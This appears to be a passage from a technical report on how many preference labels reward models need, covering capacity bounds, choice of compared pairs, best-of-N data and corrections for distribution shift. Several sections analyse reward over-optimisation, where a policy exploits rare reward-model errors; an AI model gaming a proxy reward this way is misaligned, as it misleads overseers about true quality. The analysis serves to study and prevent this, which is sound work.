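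Human labels are noisy, so no rule matches them all, but the second formula overestimates the number of labels needed if the noise is mild. Suppose the class contains the correct ordering and every label is right with probability at least ½ + g. The number needed is then of order d/(4g²ε), ignoring a logarithmic factor. If labels are right 73% of the time, ranking all but 5% of pairs correctly takes about 95,000 labels by this formula. The second formula gives 1.9 million, because noise shrinks a 5-point difference in error to 2.3 points, as in a win-rate test (own calculations). Pairs of almost equal quality violate the assumption about g, but mistakes on them also reduce true reward very little.

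Asking labellers for more than a binary choice does not remove the effect of model capacity. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, compare binary labels with numerical scores for K responses to each of M problems. They give a requirement of order MK² log K + d/ε² for binary labels and MK + d/ε² for scores, so the capacity term, d/ε², is the same for both. Their first term for binary labels looks too large, since labelling every pair without noise determines the ranking with only K(K − 1)/2 labels per problem. Choosing the comparisons well can help more. Xie and colleagues proved that, for noiseless labels and favourable classes, it can reduce the factor 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

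### Why the bounds are uninformative for large reward models

For a linear score the VC dimension equals the number of weights, but for a deep network it can be far larger. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) bounds it for networks whose units compute piecewise-linear functions, such as the common ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. With W weights and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is at most of order W × L × log W and at least of order W × L × log(W/L). The lower bound comes from a construction that stores the labels of many examples in the binary digits of a single weight and uses the later layers to extract them, so a deeper network can extract more digits.

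Their explicit formulas give a largest VC dimension of between 100 billion and 1.4 trillion for networks with a billion weights in 33 layers (own calculations). Comparing two responses means running the network on each with the same weights, which doubles the number of units but doesn't change the order of the VC dimension. The formula for a class that contains a perfect rule gives about 6 trillion labels for a VC dimension of 100 billion and ε = 0.05.

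The construction needs weights with more than 100 binary digits, which real reward models don't have. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so its VC dimension can't exceed 16 billion. Guarding against any wrong setting that fits the labels by luck still takes about 220 billion noiseless labels (own calculations). Aouad and colleagues used at most 300,000 comparisons in their gold-model experiments.

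Transformers, the networks behind language models, do no better. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order L × W × log(TW) for inputs of T tokens, with a nearly matching lower bound. The result covers "hard" attention, in which each position reads only from the positions that match it best. For a fixed choice of those positions and of active ReLU units, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and the proof counts the possible choices. This argument fails for the softmax attention used in real models, which takes a smooth weighted average. For softmax transformers, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound of order T⁴ in the input length and constructs transformers with a VC dimension of order T. These two orders differ by a factor of T³, which is a billion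 at 1,000 tokens.

Theorists call an error bound vacuous when it is trivially high. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the example of a bound above 100%. For a choice between two responses, even a 50% bound guarantees nothing better than guessing. Training can still succeed when the bound is vacuous. Gao and colleagues trained reward models with up to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 labels, and the models learned. The classical bounds must hold for every distribution of pairs and every rule that fits the labels, whereas real training starts from a pretrained language model and usually ends at an ordinary rule close to it.

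### Replacing the count of weights

Rademacher complexity measures a class's capacity on the kind of data the developer has. To estimate it, the developer replaces each label with a coin flip sᵢ = ±1, finds the rule h in the class that best fits the flips, and averages its fit, (1/n) Σ sᵢh(zᵢ), over many sets of flips. The average is 1 for a class that can fit any labels and 0 for a single fixed rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error on new pairs is at most the sum of its training error, this complexity and √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

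This measure can take account of the size of the weights as well as their number. Suppose the differences in a linear score never exceed 5, so the Bradley–Terry model never gives a preference a probability above 99.3%. If the developer enforces this by limiting the lengths of θ and z, about 104,000 labels guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the average log-loss on new pairs is within 0.05 of the training loss (own calculation). The number is the same for 1,000 features and for a million. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives a uniform-convergence bound for Bradley–Terry reward models, under a condition that bounded rewards satisfy. *LEASE* (2024) derives a Rademacher bound for reward models trained partly on machine-generated labels, and errors in those labels loosen the bound.

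The method usually fails again for a large network. If the network can perfectly fit labels chosen by coin flips, its complexity is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Compression bounds measure the capacity of the model that training selected, not of the whole class. Before the labels arrive, the developer fixes a code that turns every possible model into a string of bits. A model whose string has C bits gets a share 2^(−C) of the permitted failure probability, and a suitable code keeps the shares from adding up to more than 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model satisfies

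error ≤ training error + √((C log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The penalty for a model that takes C bits to describe is therefore the same as if the developer had tried 2^C fixed models. The description can refer to the pretrained language model, provided that its makers did not train it on these labels, so C counts only the bits needed to describe how training on the labels changed it. PAC-Bayes bounds ("probably approximately correct", plus a Bayesian prior) generalise this by replacing C log 2 with the KL divergence between a distribution over models chosen after seeing the labels and one fixed beforehand.

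*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces informative bounds of this type from small networks in 2017 to language models such as LLaMA 2. Progress depended largely on compression. For MobileViT, an image classifier, one bound put the error on ImageNet at no more than 40.9%, which is informative because the task has 1,000 categories.

### A tight bound for a given reward

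*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives informative bounds for a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The reward came from a program that checks answers, for example by running unit tests. The researchers first trained a "teacher" by adding a moderately large set of new weights to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained a much smaller set of changes, the "student", to match the teacher's token probabilities. The student had 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all, and each number was then rounded to one of five levels.

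The complete change to the model took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte. On average the students were 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers, and they kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy. With n training prompts and k responses sampled for each, the guarantee is

accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) × √((C log 2 + 2 log C + log(2/δ)) / (2n)).

Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts with 64 responses each, which adds a further penalty of about 2 points (own calculation). In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. Training the small set of changes directly, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average. Applying a standard adapter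 to the 4-billion-parameter model gave vacuous bounds.

The guarantee covers the compressed student, not the more accurate teacher, and only on prompts from the training distribution. It also takes the reward as given, so if the unit tests miss a bug, programs with that bug still count towards the certified accuracy. The bound limits how far performance on the proxy can fall on new prompts, but it doesn't limit the gap between the proxy and the true reward, so it doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

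*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) splits the difference between a policy's measured and true performance into a sampling error, an error from the learned reward, and an error from a common approximation of the KL penalty. More prompts and responses reduce the sampling error. The reward error is at most a coverage coefficient times the reward model's root mean squared error on the labelled distribution. Preference labels do not measure this root mean squared error directly, because it compares the learned reward with the true one.

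### No informative bound yet for a preference-trained reward model

Nobody appears to have published a computed, informative bound for a reward model trained on preference labels. *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a PAC-Bayes formula for one, but no numerical value. Its model predicts hidden variables for each example, such as how much safety matters for a prompt, and the penalty includes a KL divergence summed over all n examples. If the average divergence per example stays at κ̄, the penalty approaches √(κ̄/2) rather than zero as labels accumulate. Keeping it below 10 points would require κ̄ to be below 0.02 (own calculation). The formula also omits a penalty for the network's trained weights, although the theorem it relies on requires one for everything chosen using the labels.

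The closest success is *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026), which covers models that classify a single response as safe or unsafe. Lamb and colleagues adapted five existing safety models to four benchmarks and obtained informative and often tight bounds. Their tightness depended more on the size of the adaptation than on the size of the underlying model. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the smallest adaptation took 576 bits, of which 512 recorded the scale of the numbers in each layer. Sharing one scale across all the layers cut the total to 80 bits. Keeping the capacity penalty to 5 points takes about 83,000 labels for 576 bits and 13,000 for 80 bits, using the simple formula above plus the paper's allowance for marking where the string ends (own calculations). The paper uses a sharper formula that needs fewer labels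 when the training error is low.

Their method could in principle carry over to pairs of responses. UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for *VRM*, has 64,000 annotations. If these are treated as independent comparisons, a reward model that was 70% accurate in training and took 7,726 bits, like the mathematics student of Zhu and colleagues, would have a guaranteed accuracy of just under 50%, no better than guessing. At 3,426 bits, the guarantee would be 56% (own calculations). It is not known whether a reward model can be compressed that far without losing accuracy. The guarantee also holds only while the model that writes the responses stays the same, so optimising that model against the reward model invalidates the guarantee.

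### Fresh labels carry no capacity charge

A developer measuring a trained reward model's accuracy can avoid the problem by collecting new labels once the model is final. Because the model was chosen without reference to those labels, about 600 of them are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that its error rate on new pairs is at most 5 percentage points above the measured rate, whether it has a thousand weights or a hundred billion. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for testing on a new subject area, where the terms containing C disappear if the choice of model did not depend on the test data.

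Lamb and colleagues prefer to certify a model on its own training labels because labelled safety data can be scarce and held-out tests don't show why a model generalises. But a held-out test needs far fewer labels. It reaches a 5-point margin with 600, while the simple formula requires about 13,000 for the same margin with an 80-bit adaptation. Bounds that depend on capacity are more useful for understanding how many labels training itself may need.

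The developer must not also use these labels to choose among k models, because reusing them would again make the number of labels needed grow with log k. The labels also measure accuracy only on the kind of response that people labelled.

### When a smaller model is worse

All these bounds are lower for smaller classes, but they limit only part of the error. A learned rule's error is the error of the best rule in the class (the approximation error) plus the excess over that rule (the estimation error). More labels reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error, which tends to grow as the class gets smaller.

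Gans's three-response example shows how a small class can cause over-optimisation. Suppose the reward model sees only one feature, how confident a response sounds, with values of 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. A linear score on this feature can only rank the responses C, A, B or the reverse, so no weight gives the correct order, A, B, C. Training on base-policy pairs picks C, A, B because most of those pairs compare A with B, which this ranking orders correctly. The class has a VC dimension of 1, so a few labels are enough to learn its best rule, but that rule ranks the worst response, C, first however many labels it is trained on. Strong optimisation then moves the policy to C. Adding a second feature that marks C raises the VC dimension to 2 and makes the correct order possible, although the developer still needs enough labels on C to learn it.

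The right capacity therefore increases with the number of labels. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) balances the two kinds of error by letting the network's depth grow with the square root of the number of comparisons, n. The resulting bound on regret shrinks as n^(−s/[(D + 2s)(3 − 2α)]), where D is the number of input dimensions, s measures how smooth the true reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, is higher when preferences are clearer. With D = 10 and s = 2, halving the bound takes about 128 times as many labels when α is close to 1, and about 2 million times as many when it is close to 0 (own calculations). Language has far more than ten dimensions, so a reward model that learned from labels alone would need an impractical number of them. Pretraining matters because it supplies features in which the true reward may be much simpler.

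Comparing training error with error on fresh labels helps show which problem a developer has. A large gap points to estimation error, which more labels or a smaller model class would reduce. If both errors are high and nearly equal, more labels of the same kind will help little. The cause may then be label noise rather than a lack of capacity, because when labels are right only 73% of the time, even the true reward disagrees with 27% of them.

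## Choosing which pairs of responses to compare

Each label measures only the difference between two scores, so one training set can determine a reward much better than another with the same number of labels. Suppose people compare short answers with each other and long answers with each other, but hardly ever compare a short answer with a long one. The labels then show which answer is best within each group, but give little evidence of whether long answers are better than short ones. Comparisons between the groups matter because optimising a policy against the reward can move it towards either group.

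### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues trace the difference between training sets to two quantities. The margin of a pair is the difference between its true scores, Δr = r(x, y) − r(x, y′). Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs link all the responses on which the reward will be tested. For any two candidate rewards f and g in the model class, one can ask how much they disagree on the training pairs and how much they disagree on the test responses. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the two:

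λ = min over f, g of [mean of (Δf − Δg)² over training pairs] / [variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt].

If λ is close to zero, two candidates can differ widely on the test responses but nearly agree on every training pair, so the labels provide little evidence for distinguishing them.

The error bound assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the class contains the true reward r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward r̂ then satisfies

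mean of (Δr̂ − Δr)² over test pairs ≤ (C/λ) × (ℜ + M√(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here ℜ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of its capacity, and the term after it allows for an unlucky draw of labels. Dividing by λ converts an error on the training pairs into an error on the test pairs. C and M depend on the largest score the class allows. C grows roughly as e^(2B) if scores lie between −B and B, because labels on very unequal pairs nearly always favour the same response and so give little information about how far apart the scores are.

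A pair keeps its correct order whenever the error in its estimated difference is smaller than its margin. For any threshold t, this gives

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least t) − (mean squared error) / t².

Since ℜ typically shrinks as 1/√n, the bound requires four times as many labels when connectivity halves. This is pessimistic, because when each response has its own score, the variance of the estimates shrinks as 1/n and twice as many labels are enough.

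Pukdee and colleagues varied each factor in simulations with 16 items and a small neural network. They widened the narrowest margins by replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. This raised accuracy substantially when labels were few, but the advantage faded as n grew. They varied connectivity by keeping the true scores and making the rejected responses increasingly bad or increasingly good. Connectivity was about 4 near the middle of this range and fell to 0.03 at one extreme and 0.006 at the other. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing rejected responses to maximise connectivity helped only when margins were already wide.

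They also trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback pairs, which a separate reward model had relabelled.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

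SHP did better than the two datasets that emphasise safety despite its narrower margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and was no less accurate. UltraFeedback also scored only 0.0009 against its own test set, although connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution. The lowest ratio over thousands of features is probably hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs, so these results only weakly support using connectivity as a diagnostic.

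### Two groups of responses

A prompt might have four short and four long answers of similar quality, which gives 12 pairs within the groups and 16 pairs across them. With 700 labels, an even design collects 25 on every pair, while a clustered design collects 57 on each within-group pair and one on each cross-group pair.

*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) treats such a design as an electrical network. Each response is a junction, and each compared pair is a wire whose conductance is the number of labels times σ′, the slope of the logistic function at the true score difference. The slope is ¼ when the scores are equal and lower when they differ. The variance of an estimated score difference is then approximately the effective resistance between the two responses. The paper proves this for large networks under a balance condition. For a small, fixed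 set of responses, the same formula is the standard large-sample approximation, which is rough when a compared pair has few labels.

Many parallel paths connect any two short answers, so the resistance between them is low. But current from the short group to the long group has to pass through the cross-group wires. In the clustered design, these wires have a total conductance of 16 × ¼ = 4, so the offset between the groups' average scores has a variance of ¼ and a standard error of 0.5. In the even design, the conductance is 400 × ¼ = 100 and the standard error is 0.1. All the figures in the table are this report's own calculations.

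| | Even design | Clustered design |
|---|---|---|
| Labels within groups | 300 | 684 |
| Labels across groups | 400 | 16 |
| Standard error of a within-group difference | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Standard error of the offset between groups | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Connectivity λ | 2.29 | 0.09 |

The clustered design is slightly better than the even design at ranking answers within each group, but far worse at ranking the groups against each other. If the short answers are better by 0.5 on average, the clustered design ranks the long ones higher about one time in six, while the even design almost never does. Optimisation magnifies this error. At β = 10, overrating the long group by 0.5 multiplies the odds of every long answer against every short one by e⁵, or about 150, while overrating it by 0.1 multiplies them by only 2.7 (own calculations).

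A held-out test on the same mix of pairs would hardly reveal the problem. Only 2.3% of the labels are on cross-group pairs, so reversing the order of the groups can't change the measured accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points. Bringing the standard error of the offset down to 0.1 would take 17,500 labels collected in the same proportions, but only 384 extra labels on cross-group pairs (own calculations).

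If no labels compare responses from one group with responses from the other, connectivity is zero and the offset between the groups could be anything. Unlike the unknown constant for each prompt, this offset affects the policy, because both groups contain responses to the same prompt.

Shared features can sometimes make up for missing comparisons between groups. If length varies within each group, a linear reward model can learn the weight on length from within-group labels and use it to estimate how the groups compare. It can't do this for a feature that never varies within a group, such as language when one group is in English and the other in French. Shared features may also explain why comparing responses to different prompts made labelling more efficient in most cases in *Reviving The Classics* (2025). Those comparisons can improve the feature weights even though the per-prompt constants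 they reveal don't affect the policy. However, people may find them harder to judge.

### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Connectivity reflects only the worst-measured difference, so the clustered design has a low λ even though its within-group estimates are precise. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) similarly criticises bounds based on the spectral gap, which is proportional to λ in this example, and points to effective resistance as the relevant quantity.

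Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, weight each error by its effect on the final policy. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Under their assumptions, which include a policy class that contains the best policy, the loss in the KL-penalised objective is of order

trace(I × Σ⁺) / n.

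The matrix Σ describes how much information the chosen pairs give about each parameter, Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, and I describes how strongly the policy responds to each parameter. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any method of learning from the labels. In the two-group example, if the policy produces all eight answers equally often, the trace is 4.3 times as large for the clustered design as for the even one (own calculation), so the clustered design would need about 4.3 times as many labels for the same average loss. This ratio is smaller than the 25-fold difference in connectivity because the clustered design measures only one of the seven independent score differences badly.

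The matrices depend on the unknown best policy, so in practice Han and colleagues substitute the base policy. A developer can then cheaply generate many responses and choose the pairs before paying for any labels. In their simulations, the base policy worked almost as well as the true best policy. Picking responses in proportion to their base-policy probability did poorly and hardly improved with more labels, because it kept comparing the same few common responses.

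The method also helped with real language models. With 175 labelled pairs of film reviews, it gave GPT-2 Large a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs did. On HH-RLHF, a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 available pairs. GPT-4.1 preferred its responses more often when the training pairs were chosen by the method than when they were arbitrary. Because the judge was a language model, the size of the benefit for human readers is unknown.

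### Training pairs from best-of-N sampling

Developers often build training pairs by drawing N responses from the base policy and asking a labeller to pick the best. They pair it with a rejected response, which can be a random one of the others ("best-vs-random") or the worst ("best-vs-worst"). With N = 2, both methods are ordinary pairwise comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same three researchers as the connectivity bound, analyses how N affects what a reward model learns.

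The cleanest case takes the rejected response from a separate draw. Let F(y) be the share of base-policy responses that are no better than y. The best of N responses is y with probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F⁻ counts only strictly worse responses. The reward that best fits the resulting pairs is the logarithm of this probability divided by the base probability of y. It ranks responses correctly, and its margins grow linearly:

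Δ = N log(F(y)/F(y′)) + a term that stays bounded as N grows.

When each individual response is rare, this margin is close to (N − 1) log(F(y)/F(y′)). The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and the median is 0.59 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16. Between the 99th and 90th percentiles, where a strongly optimised policy has to choose, it is only 0.10 for N = 2 and 1.4 for N = 16. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch of N, these last two margins rise to 2.4 and 36 (own calculations).

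A larger N reduces connectivity because it concentrates the comparisons on fewer pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves that connectivity is at least a constant times p^N, where p is the smallest base probability of any response. The upper bound is a constant times a^N + a, where a is the base probability of a set of low-reward responses. The second a doesn't shrink as N grows, so the theorem doesn't prove that connectivity falls exponentially.

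When the rejected response is drawn separately, nearly every pair matches the top response with a typical one as N grows, and this star-shaped network still links all the responses. If all responses are equally likely and all have different scores, connectivity is only halved compared with random pairs (own calculation). Best-vs-worst pairs instead converge on the single pair of best and worst responses, so labels on everything in between become exponentially rare.

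In simulations with a separately drawn rejected response, larger N gave higher accuracy with few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8. Besides weaker connectivity, the scoring method may also have contributed to this. The true scores were cosine similarities, which can't exceed 1, and a network that scores responses the same way can't represent the wide margins that a large N produces, however many pairs it is trained on.

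A second experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a gold reward model as the labeller. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. The smaller N never overtook the larger one, although it had in the simulations. Best-vs-worst beat best-vs-random when there were few pairs, and the two did about equally well when there were many.

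The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the bottleneck. That advice counts choosing the best of N as one label. Finding the best of N by pairwise comparison takes N − 1 comparisons. The paper gives an upper bound of log₂ N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of 16 for 2,048 prompts takes 30,720 pairwise judgements, compared with 8,192 for N = 2 (own calculations). A large N saves human effort in this experiment only if picking the best of 16 takes less work than four pairwise judgements. That is plausible for images, which people can compare quickly, but less so for long answers. The gold model's choices were also free of errors, but a person choosing among 16 similar answers would often pick the wrong one.

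The margin between two responses is also wider when more of the base policy's output falls between them in quality. The researchers tested this with 512 pairs and N = 4 on datasets for safety, school mathematics and general instructions. Adding low-scoring responses helped most on safety, where the test is to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones. Adding high-scoring responses lowered accuracy on all three.

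### Why pairs from the same batch break the Bradley–Terry form

Pukdee and colleagues show that data fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly when there is a positive function h such that, for every pair, the probability of "y chosen, y′ rejected" divided by the probability of "y′ chosen, y rejected" equals h(y)/h(y′). Drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently guarantees this. It also means that the rejected response is sometimes the better one, and this noise sets the scale of the scores. With N = 4, a response at the 90th percentile is chosen in 85% of its pairings with the median response (own calculation).

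Best-vs-random and best-vs-worst take both responses from the same batch, so an accurate labeller always chooses the better response. The ratio would then have to be infinite, so training keeps widening the score differences until the scores reach a limit or training is stopped early, as with any noiseless labels. If the scores are bounded, the learned differences approach those from independent draws as N grows. The mean squared gap is at most of order 1/(N − 1) for best-vs-random and shrinks exponentially for best-vs-worst. Human mistakes would reverse some labels, but not necessarily at the rates a Bradley–Terry model requires. Fitting one anyway recovers the closest Bradley–Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears.

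The ranking can still be right, but the scale of the scores then partly reflects how training was limited. A value of β that is mild for one such reward model can therefore be strong for another. Drawing the rejected response separately avoids the problem but requires generating one more response per pair.

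## Allowing for the shift that optimisation causes

Optimisation can make some responses thousands of times more common than they were in the labelled data. A fault too rare to affect a reward model's held-out accuracy can therefore determine how the optimised policy behaves.

### How a rare fault becomes common

Suppose the base policy produces a bad response with probability q = 0.0001. The reward model gives all other responses the same score but scores the bad ones higher by a margin m. Optimisation at inverse temperature β multiplies the odds of a bad response by exp(βm). If βm = 10, this factor is about 22,000, and the odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2.2 to 1. About 69% of the optimised policy's responses are then bad. Best-of-N would need an N of about 11,600 to reach the same share. (All figures in this subsection are own calculations.)

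Held-out labels give almost no warning of over-optimisation. Only about 0.02% of random pairs from the base policy include a bad response, so even if the reward model ranks every such pair wrongly, its accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points. A test on 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of including no bad response, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 15,000 pairs.

The share of bad responses also rises quickly as β increases, from 1.5% of the output at βm = 5 to 23% at βm = 8 and 94% at βm = 12. It reaches half when βm = log(1/q), about 9.2 here. If the fault were ten times rarer, βm would only have to rise by another 2.3 to reach half, but finding the fault would take ten times as many labels.

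### The coverage coefficient

The coverage coefficient limits how much a shift in the policy can magnify the reward model's errors. Let η be the root mean squared error of the learned reward r̂ on base-policy responses, after a shift for each prompt that makes the average error zero. (The shift doesn't affect the policy.) The average error on another policy π's responses is the base-policy average with each response reweighted:

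E_π[|r̂ − r|] = E_π₀[(π/π₀) × |r̂ − r|].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. This gives

E_π[|r̂ − r|] ≤ √K(π) × η, where K(π) = E_π₀[(π/π₀)²] = E_π[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)].

The coverage coefficient K(π) equals 1 for the base policy and 50 for a policy that always returns response C in Gans's example. For the optimised policy in the example above, it is about 4,730, although the KL divergence from the base policy is only 5.7 (own calculations). KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, so a ratio large enough to dominate K adds little to the divergence.

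Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, proved a sharper version for the gain over the base policy. The gain measured by r̂ differs from the true gain by at most √(K(π) − 1) × η, and no smaller bound holds for every error of size η. If the bad responses above are in fact no better or worse than the rest, the difference equals the bound. The error η is 0.01m on base-policy responses, but √(K − 1) is about 69, so the optimised policy's measured gain is too high by 0.69m (own calculation).

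To turn this into a bound on regret, let J(π) be a policy's average true reward and Ĵ(π) its average learned reward. For a learned policy π̂ and the best policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If π̂ maximises the learned reward, the middle bracket can't be positive. The inequality above bounds the other two brackets, so regret is at most (√K(π*) + √K(π̂)) × η.

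### From coverage to a number of labels

More labels reduce η. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied linear rewards with d features and Bradley–Terry labels. In their setting, the squared error on the labelled distribution shrinks as (d + log(1/δ))/n. If K is the larger of the two coverage coefficients, bringing regret down to ε therefore takes a number of labels of order

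n ≈ K × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

For other reward classes, another measure of capacity replaces d. With d = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 401,000 labels for K = 1, 20 million for K = 50 and 1.9 billion for K = 4,730 (own calculations).

These figures leave out constants that can be very large. In one of the guarantees below, the required number of labels includes a factor of e^(4R), where R is the range of the true reward. With R = 5, that factor alone is about 485 million (own calculation). Like the classical capacity bounds, the formula is therefore useful for comparing methods and policies, but not for deciding how many labels to collect.

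It is also a worst case over every possible error. A developer who already suspected a particular fault would need far fewer labels. For the fault above, with a label edge of 0.1, a single test needs at least about 99,000 labels on random pairs (own calculation).

### Pessimism

The regret bound has two coverage coefficients, K(π*) and K(π̂). K(π*) is often modest, because a good policy may mostly produce responses that the base policy already gives fairly often. But K(π̂) can be large, because an optimiser that maximises the learned reward will move to any rare response that the reward model overrates. The guarantee therefore has to allow for the worst-covered policy the optimiser could produce.

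Pessimism removes this dependence by judging each policy by the lowest value consistent with the labels. Suppose π̂ maximises Ĵ(π) − √K(π) × η. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − √K(π̂) × η ≥ Ĵ(π*) − √K(π*) × η ≥ J(π*) − 2√K(π*) × η.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ maximises the penalised score. Regret is now at most 2√K(π*) × η, which no longer depends on K(π̂). The same argument works with any other policy in place of π*, so π̂ is nearly as good as any policy whose responses the labels cover well.

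In Gans's example, always returning C raises the average proxy reward by 0.088, compared with 0.068 for always returning A. The root mean squared error on the base policy is 0.034 once the true reward is on the proxy's scale. Multiplying this error by √(K − 1) for each policy gives a penalty of 0.034 for A and 0.236 for C. Subtracting these penalties leaves a guaranteed gain of 0.034 for A and −0.148 for C, so the pessimistic choice is A (own calculations). To make this choice, the developer needs to know how large the errors are on average, but not which response is overrated.

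Zhu and colleagues proved that, for any number of labels n above 1, there are problems on which a policy that maximises the ordinary maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic estimate from the same labels has a regret of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), which shrinks as n grows. However, their method requires a linear reward on known, fixed features, so it doesn't apply directly to a fully trained language model.

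### Why a KL penalty is too weak

The usual KL penalty also discourages unusual responses, but it grows too slowly to match the possible error. For a policy that always returns a response with base probability q, the KL divergence is log(1/q), while the error bound grows roughly as 1/√q. When q falls from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the KL divergence rises from 9.2 to 13.8, while 1/√q rises from 100 to 1,000 (own calculations).

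Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is K(π) − 1 up to a constant factor. With penalty weight 1/β, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × max(0, β × (r̂(x, y) − c(x))),

where c(x) makes the probabilities add to one. The multiplier now grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the example with βm = 10, it is about 11 for bad responses, so their share rises from 0.01% to 0.11% instead of 69% (own calculation). The limit costs little when good responses are common, since a response with a base probability of 0.49 only needs its probability to double. But it also holds back excellent responses that the base policy rarely produces.

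Their method, χPO, applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by replacing log(π/π₀) in the training objective with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀). Huang and colleagues proved that χPO comes within ε of any chosen policy π* with on the order of K(π*) × log(|Π|/δ)/ε² labels, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare responses from the base policy, the rewards must be bounded, and the candidates must include the best policy under the chi-squared penalty. Reaching this rate also requires setting β according to K(π*), which the developer doesn't know. Otherwise, K² replaces K in the bound. They also proved that coverage of a single policy is not enough if preferences don't come from a reward.

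They illustrate the difference with four possible responses and n labelled pairs. A safe response has a true reward of ½ and a base probability of ½. Two rare responses have base probabilities of 1/(2n) each, and the labels are needed to tell which has a true reward of 1 and which has 0. The fourth response has a true reward of 0 and takes the remaining probability. There is roughly a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the labelled pairs (own calculation). The labels then give no information about which rare response is good, and the reward model may score the wrong one higher.

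No method can reliably find the best response from such data, but a good method should do at least as well as the safe response. With a KL penalty at β = 2 log n, the worthless rare response becomes as likely as the safe one, and a higher β makes things worse. A lower β would avoid most of the harm in this simple example. With n = 1,000 and β = 6.9, the loss relative to the safe response is only 0.03 (own calculation). Huang and colleagues use a more complex example to show that DPO can fail whatever the value of β.

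### When the labels come from another model

Many developers train on existing datasets, so the labelled responses come from other models. The coverage coefficient then has to compare the policy with the distribution of those responses, and a penalty for moving away from the base policy may not keep the policy close to them.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, show how one unlucky label can make training favour a bad response. In their example, the base policy produces three responses equally often, but the labels mostly cover the good response, A, and rarely the bad one, C. If C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, a person will still prefer C 27% of the time. When C appears in only one comparison and happens to win it, no other label corrects the mistake, and training pushes C's score as far above A's as it can.

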